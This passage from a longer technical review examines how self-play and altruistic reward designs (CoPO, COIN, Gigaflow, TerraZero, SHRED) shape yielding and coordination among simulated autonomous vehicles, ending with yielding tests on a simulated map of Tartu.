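CoPO gives the same weight to every vehicle within 10 metres, whoever is driving it. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Toghi, Valiente and colleagues gave separate weights to human drivers and to other automated cars. This let them ask whether automated cars that weigh each other's interests also make room for human drivers.

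### Making room at a highway merge

In their simulation, four automated cars share a highway with 20 simulated human drivers, and one vehicle has to join from a ramp. Vehicles cannot stop, and one that fails to merge hits a barrier at the end of the ramp. Each automated car chooses whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The automated cars share what they sense by radio, but not what they plan to do. Each one receives

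reward = cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · [sin(θ) · other automated cars' rewards + cos(θ) · human drivers' rewards]

The angle φ sets how much weight a car gives to others' rewards, as in CoPO, and θ divides that weight between the two groups. When both angles are 45°, a car gives a weight of 0.71 to its own reward and 0.5 to each group's. When θ is 90°, it gives no weight to human drivers. Each group's reward is the sum of its members' rewards, with human drivers weighted less the farther away they are.

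A human driver on the ramp failed to merge in most test runs when the automated cars were selfish, and also when their rewards accounted only for one another's interests. The failure rate was 12.2% when the rewards gave equal weight to automated cars and human drivers. An automated vehicle on the ramp took more risks, but still failed to merge more than a third of the time among selfish cars.

However, the reward also includes a bonus of 0.5 for a successful merge, and Toghi and colleagues acknowledge that this bonus dominates training. A car receives the bonus only through the weight it gives to the merging vehicle's group, so cars that gave no weight to human drivers gained no bonus by letting one in. The comparison mostly shows that cars make room when they receive a bonus for the merge. Removing the bonus and keeping the weights would test whether giving weight to a human driver's speed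 is enough to make cars let that driver in.

The simulated human drivers follow the IDM formula within a lane. To change lanes, they use a rule called MOBIL (Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes). A driver moves over if no one behind has to brake too hard and if

own gain in acceleration + sin(φ) · combined gain of the two drivers behind > 0.2 m/s²

Suppose a lane change would increase a driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s² and reduce that of the two drivers behind by a total of 0.4 m/s². The driver changes lanes only if the angle φ is below about 49°. Toghi and colleagues drew these angles from data on real people, but the angles affect only lane changes. The simulated drivers therefore never slow down to let someone in from the ramp, as some real drivers would, and the automated cars learned to compensate for this.

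When only the best-placed of the four automated cars was altruistic, 74.4% of merges failed, and vehicles travelled 268.5 metres on average, compared with 334.4 metres when all four were altruistic. This was partly by design, because the researchers chose starting positions from which a merge needed all the automated cars to help. In one successful run, a car slowed down, moved left to open a gap and later moved back, while the automated cars ahead of it sped up.

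Toghi and colleagues also trained cars at many values of φ between 0° and 90°. Crashes and failed merges were least common at intermediate angles. They defined the best angle as the one that minimises the average of the two rates. But a failed merge ends in a crash, so the two rates are nearly equal (12.2% and 12.8% at the best angle), and the average leaves out delay to the traffic behind. A measure that included delay might favour a different angle. The altruistic cars did not slow traffic overall, though, since both automated and human-driven cars travelled farther on average than they did when the automated cars were selfish.

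### Counting everyone on the road

*COIN* trains each vehicle to maximise its own reward plus the average reward of all vehicles on the road, including itself. With 30 vehicles, its own reward has a weight of 1 + 1/30 and each of the others' has a weight of 1/30. Yielding to a single car increases a vehicle's objective only if that car gains more than 31 times what the vehicle loses, so a vehicle has almost no reason to wave another one through. Clearing a junction that blocks all 29 others increases the objective much more easily because the small weights add up, so the objective does discourage gridlock.

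As with the credit in CoPO, a vehicle can also collect more of this average by delaying its arrival. In CoPO this incentive could distort only the choice of φ, but here it applies to the policy itself. The measured travel times show little sign of such delays. Vehicles that arrived were slower than a selfish learner using the same basic algorithm, TD3, at the Intersection (510 steps compared with 469), but faster at the Roundabout and the Bottleneck.

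*COIN* works out how one vehicle's action affects the average by using a central critic, a network that takes in every vehicle's state and action during training and predicts the group's future reward. One part of the critic learns how pairs of vehicles affect each other by predicting a vehicle's next observation and reward from what both vehicles are doing. Another part learns which vehicles matter most at a given moment. After training, each vehicle drives using only its own observations.

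The method also subtracts a second prediction, which ignores the vehicle's own action, to isolate what that vehicle contributed. In the published update rule, this subtraction cannot directly change what the policy learns, because it lowers or raises the score of every action by the same amount. Training the second prediction could still help indirectly if it improves layers shared with the critic.

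At the Intersection, the full method cut collisions from 21.8% of vehicles with the selfish TD3 learner to 3.9%. Departures from the road fell only slightly, from 5.6% to 4.1%, so the improvement came mostly from avoiding other vehicles.

It is less clear that concern for the group produced it. This table compares the selfish learner with two versions of COIN.

| | Intersection: success | Intersection: collisions | Roundabout: success | Roundabout: collisions |
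|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner (TD3) | 72.7% | 21.8% | 81.1% | 12.1% |
| COIN without the two special parts of its critic | 67.6% | 22.7% | 80.1% | 8.2% |
| Full COIN | 88.8% | 3.9% | 90.7% | 3.2% |

The stripped-down version still trains on the group's average reward, yet it succeeded no more often than the selfish learner. Adding the group's reward was evidently not enough without a critic that could trace each vehicle's effect on that reward. The comparison lacks a selfish learner whose critic has the same two parts. If that learner also did well, better prediction of other vehicles would explain most of the improvement.

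### Rewarding predictability

A car can also help others by doing what they expect. In *Post-Training of Vision-Language Agents for Decentralized Autonomous Vehicle Coordination*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, Cole (2026) proposes a penalty for surprising other drivers, adapted from a method called expectation alignment (ELIGN). A small network predicts two cars' relative position at the next step, and the penalty is the squared error of that prediction. Cole plans to add the penalty to the training of Alpamayo-R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model that turns camera images into a written explanation and a planned path.

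The proposed test is a good one for negotiation because four cars reach an intersection without signals at the same time, so arrival order cannot settle who goes first. Cole plans to compare the socially trained model with the original Alpamayo-R1 and with policies trained from scratch with PPO and a multi-agent version of it. The measures include collisions, the time until all cars have cleared the intersection, and the share of runs in which no car gets through before a time limit. Cole will rule out any version that crashes more often than the original model.

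The thesis reports no measured results for the trained model. Its conclusion describes improvements over the original, but its abstract says the benchmark results are pending, and its list of next steps shows that the training program did not yet update the driving model. The figures it gives come from checks of the reward. On one recorded run, the penalty averaged 0.197 per step before weighting, compared with an average task reward of 0.501. At the weight of 0.1 that Cole chose for the main experiment, the penalty would subtract only about 0.02 per step.

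The prediction network's training data are a more serious problem. In the 21 training runs, the car's speed stayed between 12.1 and 14.4 m/s and the other vehicle was never closer than 44 metres. The data therefore include no examples of a car slowing down to yield or of two cars meeting at a crossing, the situations where the penalty is supposed to help.

A car can also be predictable without considering the interests of others. A car that never gives way is easy to predict, and so are four cars that all sit still. The penalty would encourage a car to show early that it has decided to go, which could help the others respond, but another part of the reward has to make one of the cars decide to go.

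### Selfish drivers and stable outcomes

Yan and Liu take the opposite approach. They leave each driver selfish and ask which rewards guarantee that selfish improvements lead somewhere stable. Their condition has two parts:

- Each car's reward is a sum of terms that depend only on its own driving, such as speed and comfort, and terms that it shares equally with one other car, such as a penalty for coming too close.
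- Each car's next position and speed depend only on its current state and its own action.

They argue that under this condition, driving is a Markov potential game, which is a potential game played over a series of steps. If one driver gains by changing policy alone, the potential rises by exactly the same amount. The potential is the sum of all the cars' own terms and the shared terms, with each shared term counted once.

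The two-car crossing game fits this pattern. Give each car an own term of 0.4 for going and 0 for yielding. Then add a shared term of −1.4 if both go, 0.6 if exactly one goes and 0.2 if neither does. These add up to the payoffs in the original table. If A goes and B yields, for example, A gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and B gets 0 + 0.6 = 0.6. The potential is

| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −0.6 | 1.0 |
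| A yields | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Suppose both cars are yielding and A decides to go. A's payoff rises from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.8, and the potential also rises by 0.8. If both are going and B decides to yield, B's payoff and the potential both rise by 1.6. Every selfish improvement raises the potential, so if the cars take turns improving, they must stop at one of the two cells in this table where the potential is 1.0. Because both cells have the same potential, it does not settle which car should go.

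Shared terms with opposite signs can break the guarantee. Suppose vehicle A is rewarded for driving in vehicle B's lane, where it benefits from B's slipstream, while B is rewarded for having a lane to itself. Whenever they share a lane, B moves away and A follows, so no arrangement of lanes is stable.

A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes the other cars' paths stay the same when one car changes its policy. This holds for cars that follow fixed plans. But if car A starts driving faster and car B brakes in response, B loses some of its reward for speed. That loss lowers the potential but not A's reward, so the two no longer change by the same amount. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to negotiation, in which each driver's moves depend on the other's.

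In their experiment, Yan and Liu trained one shared network for nine cars at a highway merge, where each car controlled only its acceleration. The training maximised the potential directly. Because the potential includes every car's terms for speed and comfort, a car could improve it by slowing down a little to save another car a longer delay, so in practice the training still made cars take each other's interests into account. The network also received each car's index and lane, so the cars could easily behave differently from one another.

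They compared this policy with one trained on the same reward but alone among IDM cars. Each policy drove the merging car in 500 test scenes per type of traffic.

| Surrounding cars | Jointly trained policy: collisions | Jointly trained policy: average speed | Policy trained alone: collisions | Policy trained alone: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained policy | 0% | 11.0 m/s | 0% | 12.0 m/s |
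| IDM | 0% | 5.7 m/s | 0% | 9.7 m/s |
| Constant speed | 3.1% | 1.8 m/s | 3.1% | 2.1 m/s |

Joint training did not reduce collisions in any of these settings, but it made the ride much smoother. Among copies of itself, the jointly trained policy had an average acceleration of about 0.5 m/s², compared with 3.0 m/s² for the policy trained alone. In a separate test with recorded motorway traffic, which cannot react, the jointly trained policy had no collisions in 100 merges, while the policy trained alone averaged 3.6.

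### Too little concern and too much

The jointly trained car slowed by almost half when IDM cars replaced its usual partners. The car trained alone slowed by only a fifth, but it had the advantage of having practised among IDM cars. A plausible explanation is that the jointly trained car had learned to expect others to make room, and waited when they didn't. If so, considerate training slows a car down among drivers who aren't considerate in return, even when it causes no crashes.

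*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) measured the drawbacks of altruism more directly, in a study of route choice. Automated cars that chose routes to benefit others had 23% more delay, while human drivers gained only slightly and traffic as a whole became less efficient. Choosing a route is different from yielding at a junction, but the result shows that one vehicle's sacrifice may not help others much. The outcome was more extreme in Peng and colleagues' Parking Lot, where vehicles rewarded only for their neighbours' success hardly ever reached their own destinations.

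The evidence that too little concern for others causes problems is strongest where one driver can block another completely. On Toghi and colleagues' ramp, selfish traffic left a merging vehicle with nowhere to go. Elsewhere, avoiding a crash is often in a selfish car's own interest. In Yan and Liu's study, for example, the policy trained alone merged without a collision in both kinds of traffic that reacted to it.

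People may also take advantage of a car that always gives way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a remedy with people driving alongside a virtual automated car. When a person bullied the car, it considered the responses that would punish the person enough and chose the one that set itself back least, assuming that the person would then react in their own best interest. This discouraged people from bullying it. None of the rewards for concern described above includes such a response. A fixed weight on other drivers' interests cannot provide one, because it does not change with how those drivers behave.

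## Driving learned from billions of simulated interactions: Gigaflow and TerraZero

Gigaflow, Apple's self-play system, relies on a very large amount of simulated driving and gives a driver no reward for anyone else's success. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. One network with about three million parameters controlled all of these road users. In under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, the drivers covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving.

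The team stretched, skewed and mirrored eight synthetic road maps into 128 variants. Drivers started at random places and headed for random destinations, so nobody arranged their encounters in advance. A driver observed the nearby lanes, road edges and signals, along with the position, heading, speed and size of up to 20 other road users, but not where they were going.

### The reward

At the start of each run, the simulator draws most of the reward's weights at random for each driver.

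| Term | Effect on the driver's reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | Fixed |
| Collision | −(weight + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | −weight for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the driver exceeds | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | Penalty for driving against the lane's direction, tiny bonus for staying parallel to it | 0.00025 to 0.025 per second |
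| Lane position | Penalty for straying from a preferred position in the lane | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Movement | Bonus for driving forwards along the lane at more than 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | −weight | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Red light | −weight for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Tiny penalty, except when the driver is stationary | 0.000025 per second |

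Pal and colleagues' experiments tested whether keeping to one side of the road and stopping at red lights would emerge. Here the reward directly encourages both, so neither is emergent. But no reward term covers who goes first at a merge or an unmarked crossing, and the traffic lights often don't settle it either. A fifth of runs have no traffic lights, and in the other runs 5% of the lights are permanently green, so a driver with a green light may still meet crossing traffic.

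Gigaflow's drivers also lose little reward by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a five-second wait reduces the value of a goal by only 1.7%, compared with 22% under CoPO's discount. Suppose a driver can reach a goal now by going first at 5 m/s, or five seconds later by yielding. Even if a crash has no consequence beyond the penalty, the driver should yield when the risk of a crash is above about 3% with a collision weight of 0, or about 0.5% with a weight of 3. The selfish vehicle in the earlier CoPO example should yield only above about 20%. A weaker discount and a relatively larger collision penalty may therefore produce some of the courtesy in Gigaflow that CoPO gets from its neighbourhood reward. Training CoPO's selfish baseline with a weaker discount would test this.

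### Hidden driving styles

Gigaflow gives each driver its own randomly drawn reward weights as input. Killing and colleagues used the same reward conditioning with a single number, while Gigaflow's policy receives 12. One driver may have a high collision weight and stop at every red light, while another has low weights for both collisions and red lights and runs the lights. A few are willing to drive against traffic. After training, a user can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining.

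Other drivers cannot observe these weights. The policy has met cars that approached a crossing at 8 m/s and braked, and others that approached at the same speed and didn't, so any fixed assumption about such a car will sometimes be wrong. A driver does better by leaving a margin and reacting to what the other car does next. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls this "a compelling solution" to the trouble self-play policies have with other kinds of traffic, although it notes practical drawbacks.

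But hidden weights alone do not determine who goes first. Suppose that in the two-car game each car goes if its collision weight is in the lowest third of the range. Both then go in 1/9 of encounters and both wait in 4/9, the same as if each went at random a third of the time. Patil and colleagues' agents avoided this problem by showing each other their random numbers. A Gigaflow driver can reveal its weights only through its movement, for example by slowing early, so differences in style help only if they are visible before the cars reach the crossing.

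It is unclear how much the drivers differed in their readiness to give way. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of reward weights, ran each in various recorded scenes and looked for the weights that best explained the differences between the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane mattered most. The rest of the top six concerned comfort, lane keeping and how close a driver must get to its goal. The collision weight was not in the top six. This kind of analysis may miss caution, which matters mainly in close encounters. Still, it suggests that much of the variety lay in how drivers held their lanes rather than in how they yielded.

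The team also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random. The policy did not train on the erratic drivers' own experience, but the drivers around them had to learn to cope. The team wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without needing others to cooperate.

Defensive driving can go too far. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, write that most failures of a well-trained self-play policy are timeouts, in which a car keeps yielding or stays deadlocked. Their method uses reward conditioning to repair these failures:

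1. It returns to a moment before the car got stuck and lets the car try again in several styles, from cautious to aggressive. The other cars keep their own styles and can react.
2. It accepts a retry only if the car completes its trip and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road as a result, or does so sooner than it otherwise would have.
3. It repeats the best retry with new random draws, in case the first success was luck.
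4. It trains the policy's normal style to imitate the successful driving.

Wei and colleagues report that this resolved a substantial fraction of the timeouts. In their example, retrying late in the standoff with the same style fails, but switching to an aggressive style earlier gets the car through. The retries are also a useful test of negotiation, because they change one driver's style at a known moment while the others can still respond.

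### A blocked highway and a closed road

As Gigaflow's training progressed, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw its drivers zipper merge (take turns merging from two lanes), manage congested roundabouts and resolve occasional gridlocks. They describe these behaviours without counting them, but they track how the policy improved with two diagnostic tests.

In one test, an obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one, and a copy of the policy drives each car. The team ran the test 100 times at each of several stages of training. A transition is one driver's experience of one time step.

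| Transitions seen in training | Result at the obstruction |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Cars leave their lanes and crash. |
| 1 billion | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get past. |
| 5 billion | Some cars merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail. |
| 10 billion | Cars in the leftmost lane sometimes get past. |
| 100 billion (10¹¹) | Cars in every lane reliably get past, without incidents. |

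The last row corresponds to about 90 million km of driving. The earlier experiments all used far less, which may be one reason why Peng and colleagues' vehicles still failed so often at their Bottleneck. In the second row, the cars no longer crashed, but those with several lanes to cross were stuck, which shows that avoiding collisions is not enough for coordination.

The test records whether each car gets past the obstruction, which cars can do without taking turns. A car in a blocked lane could wait until the open lane had emptied, or push in front of a car that brakes to avoid it. The order in which cars pass would help distinguish these cases from turn-taking. If two lanes of ten cars each merged in random order, the next car would come from the other lane about 53% of the time, compared with 100% if the lanes alternated perfectly and about 5% if one whole lane went before the other.

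In the second test, road closures force three streams of traffic into one, without traffic lights. Early in training, only cars turning right succeeded. Cars that had to turn left across traffic or make a U-turn succeeded only later, and after a trillion transitions all the cars got through reliably. Again every car used the same policy, so neither test shows whether the policy can merge among drivers that learned separately.

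### Changing one car at a time

Better evidence that the policy responds to other drivers comes from scenes in which the team scripted one nearby car. In one version that car keeps going at constant speed. In the other it does something different, and everything else stays the same. The learned driver's manoeuvre changed with it:

- If an oncoming car yields, the driver turns left in front of it. Otherwise, the driver waits.
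- If the car ahead stops unexpectedly, the driver overtakes it.
- If a neighbouring car cuts in aggressively, the driver moves out of its way.
- If a tailgater accelerates, the driver briefly enters the oncoming lane to avoid it.
- A driver that needs to turn round makes a three-point turn if an oncoming car stops, and otherwise circles the block.

The road layout and the reward are the same in both versions of a scene, so they can't explain the difference, and neither can a fixed habit such as always waiting before a left turn. The earlier experiments with merging, narrow streets and intersections mostly lacked this kind of controlled comparison. The scenes compared here were selected, however, so they show that the policy can respond in these ways but not how often it does.

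They also cover only one side of a negotiation, because the scripted car never reacts. A driver that waits for an opening and takes it would behave the same way in the left-turn scene without influencing anyone. To test the other side, researchers could put a second learned driver in the oncoming car, make the first one creep forward, and check whether the second stops sooner than it otherwise would.

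The team also measured which road users influence a decision by removing them one at a time. They calculated the mutual information between each road user's presence and the driver's choice of action, the same measure that Pal and colleagues applied to messages and turns. If a driver brakes with probability 0.9 when an oncoming car is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and the two cases are weighted equally, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

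They did the same for the value network by measuring how much its predicted reward changed. The two measures sometimes differ. When a speeding car approaches a driver waiting in a queue at a red light, the predicted reward falls because the driver is in more danger, but the driver's action may stay the same if there is nothing it can do.

Removing a road user shows whether a driver's choice depends on it, but removing a parked lorry that blocks the lane would also have a large effect. The scripted scenes are better evidence about giving way, because the other car is present in both versions and only its behaviour differs.

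### Seventeen and a half years between incidents

In a long simulation of the finished policy, a driver averaged 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). The test conditions were unusually favourable. Copies of the policy controlled all 50 drivers in each world, all with the highest collision weight used in training. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement and let drivers decide 15 times a second instead of about three. It also made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side so drivers would leave more room.

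The cars averaged about 20 km/h including stops (3 million km in 17.5 years), so they did not achieve this by standing still. The result is good evidence that careful copies of the policy can share a road network for a very long time, but we can infer little from it about how the policy would do among reckless or unfamiliar drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States, but those drivers shared the road with strangers and had to rely on their own eyesight.

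Tests on outside benchmarks better show how the policy handles unfamiliar traffic. In Waymax, a simulator based on recorded driving, the policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The team examined each collision and judged only five to be the policy's fault and avoidable. In most of the others, another car did something like swerve straight into the policy's car, or the scene began mid-collision.

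In Waymax and the similar benchmark nuPlan, versions of the IDM formula controlled the other cars, although the paper's abstract describes the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". The human recordings supplied the other cars' starting positions and, in Waymax, their paths. The policy coped well with cars it had not trained with, but IDM cars offer few chances to negotiate.

Sisask and colleagues have since worked towards reproducing Gigaflow's training with the software library PufferDrive, without attempting its benchmark scores.

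### TerraZero's busier streets

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Intuition, takes a similar approach with more varied scenes. It fills real maps with randomly placed drivers, sometimes more densely than in any recording, and adds construction zones, crashed and parked vehicles, and pedestrians who cross at crosswalks or jaywalk. Some of the moving cars follow the IDM formula in an ordinary, assertive or cautious mode, and others use a rule-based planner. Like Gigaflow, TerraZero draws reward weights at random and trains without human driving data. Wu and colleagues say the rule-based cars and random weights help break the symmetry that arises when one network drives every car.

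TerraZero enforces some traffic rules strictly. The penalty is 5 for ignoring a stop sign and at least 3 for running a red light. The penalty for a collision is between 0 and 3, plus 0.1 for each m/s of speed, so ignoring a stop sign is penalized more than most crashes. These penalties directly encourage drivers to obey signs and signals. However, the stop-sign rule only requires a driver to pause briefly and does not determine which of two waiting cars should go first. In the default training setup, each stop line's signal also runs on its own cycle, so crossing streams can have a green light at the same time, and the drivers have to work out who goes first.

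TerraZero scored 94.19 out of 100 on val14, a set of common urban driving scenes from nuPlan, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. The score combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. InterPlan modifies nuPlan scenes to include rarer situations, such as accident sites, jaywalkers, overtaking against oncoming traffic and lane changes in dense traffic. On InterPlan's official set of 80 scenes, TerraZero scored 70.87, compared with the previous best of 63.66 by a rule-based planner.

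Wu and colleagues attribute the policy's lead on InterPlan to its training on similar situations, which probably explains part of it. Testing a version trained only on ordinary traffic would show how much. The researchers also chose the policy's reward weights separately for each benchmark, so the two scores come from the same network but may reflect different driving styles.

On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along its route. It lost more points for failing to get through than for crashing, a problem much like that of the stuck cars Wei and colleagues describe. The benchmark does not record how many of these delays began with another car, so the scores cannot be used to distinguish repeated yielding from being blocked by roadworks.

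### Left-hand traffic

Wu and colleagues also report "emergent left-hand-traffic driving". They trained separate policies on different sets of maps and tested them in Singapore, where people drive on the left. A policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 for realism there, while one whose training maps included Singapore scored 0.748. Safety scores in Singapore were also high.

The policy had seen no left-hand traffic, but its input includes the direction of each nearby road segment from the map, and the reward penalises driving against the lane's direction. A driver that follows the lanes will therefore keep left in Singapore even on an empty road. Keeping left is not a convention in Lewis's sense among these drivers, because they have a reason to do it whatever the others do. In the realism test, the cars also started from recorded positions, so they were already on the correct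 side. In the safety test, all the other cars repeated recorded human driving.

The result does show that the policy can handle mirrored encounters. In Singapore, right turns cross oncoming traffic, so a policy that had learned to watch for oncoming cars only when turning left should do badly. Gigaflow's drivers had probably already practised these turns, because mirroring a map of right-hand traffic turns it into a map of left-hand traffic.

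Imitation seems to transfer less easily. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, a policy that imitated drivers in Boston reached its goal in only 42% of Singapore scenes. Self-play on Singapore's maps raised this to over 90%. The two cities have different road layouts, so the gap isn't entirely due to driving on opposite sides of the road.

To test whether drivers would choose a side of the road by themselves, researchers could remove the lane directions from both the map and the reward and see whether separate training runs settle on different sides.

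### Pedestrians and cyclists that learn too

Gigaflow's pedestrians are essentially very small vehicles that move by the same equations as cars and receive the same kinds of reward. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the TerraZero simulator to train vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together, but gave each type its own way of moving, its own rewards and its own part of the network. Pedestrians have no reward for following lanes, for example, and lose reward for walking into the road away from a crosswalk. Vehicles receive double the usual collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian, so they have more reason to yield to pedestrians than to other cars.

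The resulting driver scored 67.50 on InterPlan's 80 scenes. A version that learned only among vehicles, with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists, scored 54.19. The gap was smaller on the 335-scene set (70.14 versus 66.65). Chang and colleagues conclude that learning alongside different kinds of road user helps most in scenes with a lot of interaction.

TerraZero's results complicate this conclusion. Its driver also learned with scripted pedestrians and without cyclists that learn, yet it scored higher than SHRED's on both sets (70.87 and 71.31). Learned pedestrians are evidently not necessary for a high score, but they may still help when everything else is equal, since the two systems differ in other ways, including the type of network. The 80-scene set is also so small that 11 scenes going from zero to full marks would account for the whole 13-point gap.

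Chang and colleagues also found that pedestrians increasingly walked in groups and in similar directions as their number rose from 64 to 1,024, although each pursued only its own goal. Their baseline was pedestrians frozen in place and facing random directions. This comparison rules out crowding alone as the explanation, but not the road layout, since people who use the same crosswalks often end up close together and heading the same way. A better baseline would have pedestrians walk the same routes to their goals while ignoring one another.

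## Who yields to whom: tests on a simulated map of Tartu

Gigaflow's tests recorded whether cars got past an obstruction or a road closure, but not which car yielded. To study this, Sisask and colleagues trained cars by self-play on a map of Tartu, a mid-sized city in Estonia, and compared their driving with real traffic rules. The cars were good at avoiding one another but paid little attention to which had priority.

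### The simulated city

The team chose Tartu because it eventually wants to run its policy on a real car there. According to the University of Tartu Autonomous Driving Lab's *Demo ride*, a self-driving car already carries passengers between the city's bus stops, with a safety driver in the front seat.

The map has 436 km of drivable lanes. It includes residential streets where drivers give way to the right, roundabouts, and intersections with up to 16 incoming lanes. Each training run takes place in a random 200 by 200 metre square of the map, with 32 vehicles ranging from bicycles to buses. A tenth of these start parked. The simulator adds up to 48 more stationary vehicles, and pedestrians who cross the road along fixed paths whatever the cars do. In half the runs, all the traffic lights are off. In the others, each light starts in a random state and changes at random times.

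One network drives all the vehicles. Each vehicle observes the nearby lanes and the position, speed and size of up to 63 objects around it, but not where the others are going. The reward closely follows Gigaflow's, with randomly drawn weights that each driver can observe for itself but not for others. A driver gets 0.25 for each waypoint and loses

collision weight × (1 + 0.1 × speed in m/s)

for hitting another vehicle, where the weight is between 0 and 1. Leaving the road has a penalty of the same form. Crossing the line at a red light costs between 0 and 1. Smaller terms encourage gentle acceleration, steady movement and driving in the middle of the lane in the right direction.

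No term in the reward encourages yielding, and there is no penalty for crossing a stop line at an intersection without lights. The map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common in Tartu, so the team treated every line as a yield line, which a driver may cross without stopping if nobody is coming. For a driver with the highest collision weight, the penalty for a crash at 10 m/s is as large as the reward for eight waypoints. Both drivers at a crossing therefore have a strong reason to avoid a crash, but the reward doesn't determine which of them should wait.

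### Two cars on a collision course

For the main test, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which one car approaches an intersection or roundabout on the main road and another approaches on a side road with a stop line. They chose the starting positions so that the cars would collide if both kept a constant speed. The same policy drove both cars, with every reward weight at its maximum, so both drove as carefully as the policy allowed.

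None of the 63 scenes ended in a collision, but with so few scenes the true collision rate could be as high as about 5%. The main-road car yielded in 37 scenes (59%) and the side-road car in 26 (41%). If the cars had followed the legal priority, the side-road car would have yielded nearly every time. The split is close to even, and 63 coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about one time in five.

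The team then hid the stop lines from the cars and reran the scenes. Yielding changed in only one scene, where the side-road car unexpectedly went first when it could see the line and yielded when it couldn't. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the tests give no evidence that the policy uses stop lines.

In the original test, the side-road car yielded 41% of the time. It should have yielded much more often if the policy recognised a side road from its shape and gave way there without the line. The second result alone would not rule out that explanation.

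The repeat also suggests that the cars don't settle these encounters by chance. If they did, about half of the scenes should have ended differently the second time, unless the simulator reused the same random draws. More likely, something in each scene, such as a small difference in distance, speed or angle, decides who goes first. Both cars respond to it in compatible ways, as with "go if nearer" in the two-car game.

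The 59% is not a rate of traffic offences, because Estonia's *Road Traffic Act* (Riigikogu, 2010) defines giving way as not compelling other road users to change speed or direction abruptly. A driver on a side road may go first if the main-road driver only has to slow down a little. The team judged by eye which car yielded. Measuring how hard the main-road car braked would help to separate such cases from dangerous ones.

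The same law gives priority to the vehicle on the right when nothing else determines who goes first. Sorting the 63 scenes by which car came from the right would show whether the cars had learned this rule, or the opposite one, on their own.

The drivers did follow one rule that their training supports more directly. In 128 other scenes, a car started in the wrong lane for its turn. It changed lanes before turning in all but one. A driver can learn this without agreeing on anything with other drivers, because the waypoints come from legal routes through the lanes and the reward favours staying in a lane.

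### Waiting and walking pedestrians

In another 64 scenes, a pedestrian waited at a crosswalk. The car stopped in 39% of them. The team then made the pedestrian walk across on a fixed path. The car passed behind the pedestrian in 71% of these scenes, stopped before the crosswalk in 14%, and drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15%.

Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, which gives 85%. This is reasonable under the Estonian definition, since a driver who passes behind a pedestrian doesn't force the pedestrian to change pace. But a car that arrives late also passes behind, even if it never slows down. The two-car scenes ruled this out by putting both cars on a collision course. The researchers don't report doing the same with the pedestrians, so some of the 71% may have involved no yielding.

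The lower figure for waiting pedestrians makes sense given the training. Pedestrians in training crossed on fixed paths, so a car's stopping could never encourage one to cross. It only added some safety in case the pedestrian stepped out. The policy also receives no label for pedestrians and has to tell them apart from vehicles by their size and movement. As in Pal and colleagues' pedestrian test, a run with the crosswalk empty would be a useful control.

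Human drivers in Tartu seem more considerate towards people who are waiting. For Transpordiamet's *Liikluskäitumise monitooring 2025* (2025), the Estonian transport administration's survey of road behaviour, observers watched ten crosswalks without signals across the country. Overall, 70% of drivers gave way, compared with 69% and 61% at the two crosswalks in Tartu.

The observers counted pedestrians who clearly wanted to cross, including those standing within three metres of the road, but left out those who stepped out and forced the driver to brake. The survey is therefore closer to the test with waiting pedestrians, where the policy stopped 39% of the time, than to the one with pedestrians who keep walking regardless. The comparison is still rough, because the crosswalks were different and some of the surveyed pedestrians were already walking.

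### Stop signs and a way round red lights

The team also tested its policies in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator with scripted traffic. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies a driver's score for a route by 0.8 for each stop sign it runs and by 0.7 for each red light. A driver that ran two of each would keep 31% of its score.

The policy ran many stop signs, as one would expect of a driver that had learned to treat them as yield signs. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 violations:

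- In 62%, there was no other vehicle at the intersection, or none that the car needed to interact with.
- In 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the place where the sign required it.
- In 14%, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

Most of these violations would be harmless at a yield sign. The roughly 16 dangerous ones are failures to yield, but the policy's overall rate of failing to yield can't be estimated from them because the sample contains only violations. There is some evidence that the policy responds to other drivers, since in the recordings it stopped at these signs only when another vehicle was approaching.

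The red-light violations had a different cause. The researchers inspected 110 of them and estimate that in 84%, the light turned red after the car had crossed the line. CARLA penalises a car that has not fully entered the intersection by then, whereas the training simulator penalised a car only for touching the line while the light was red.

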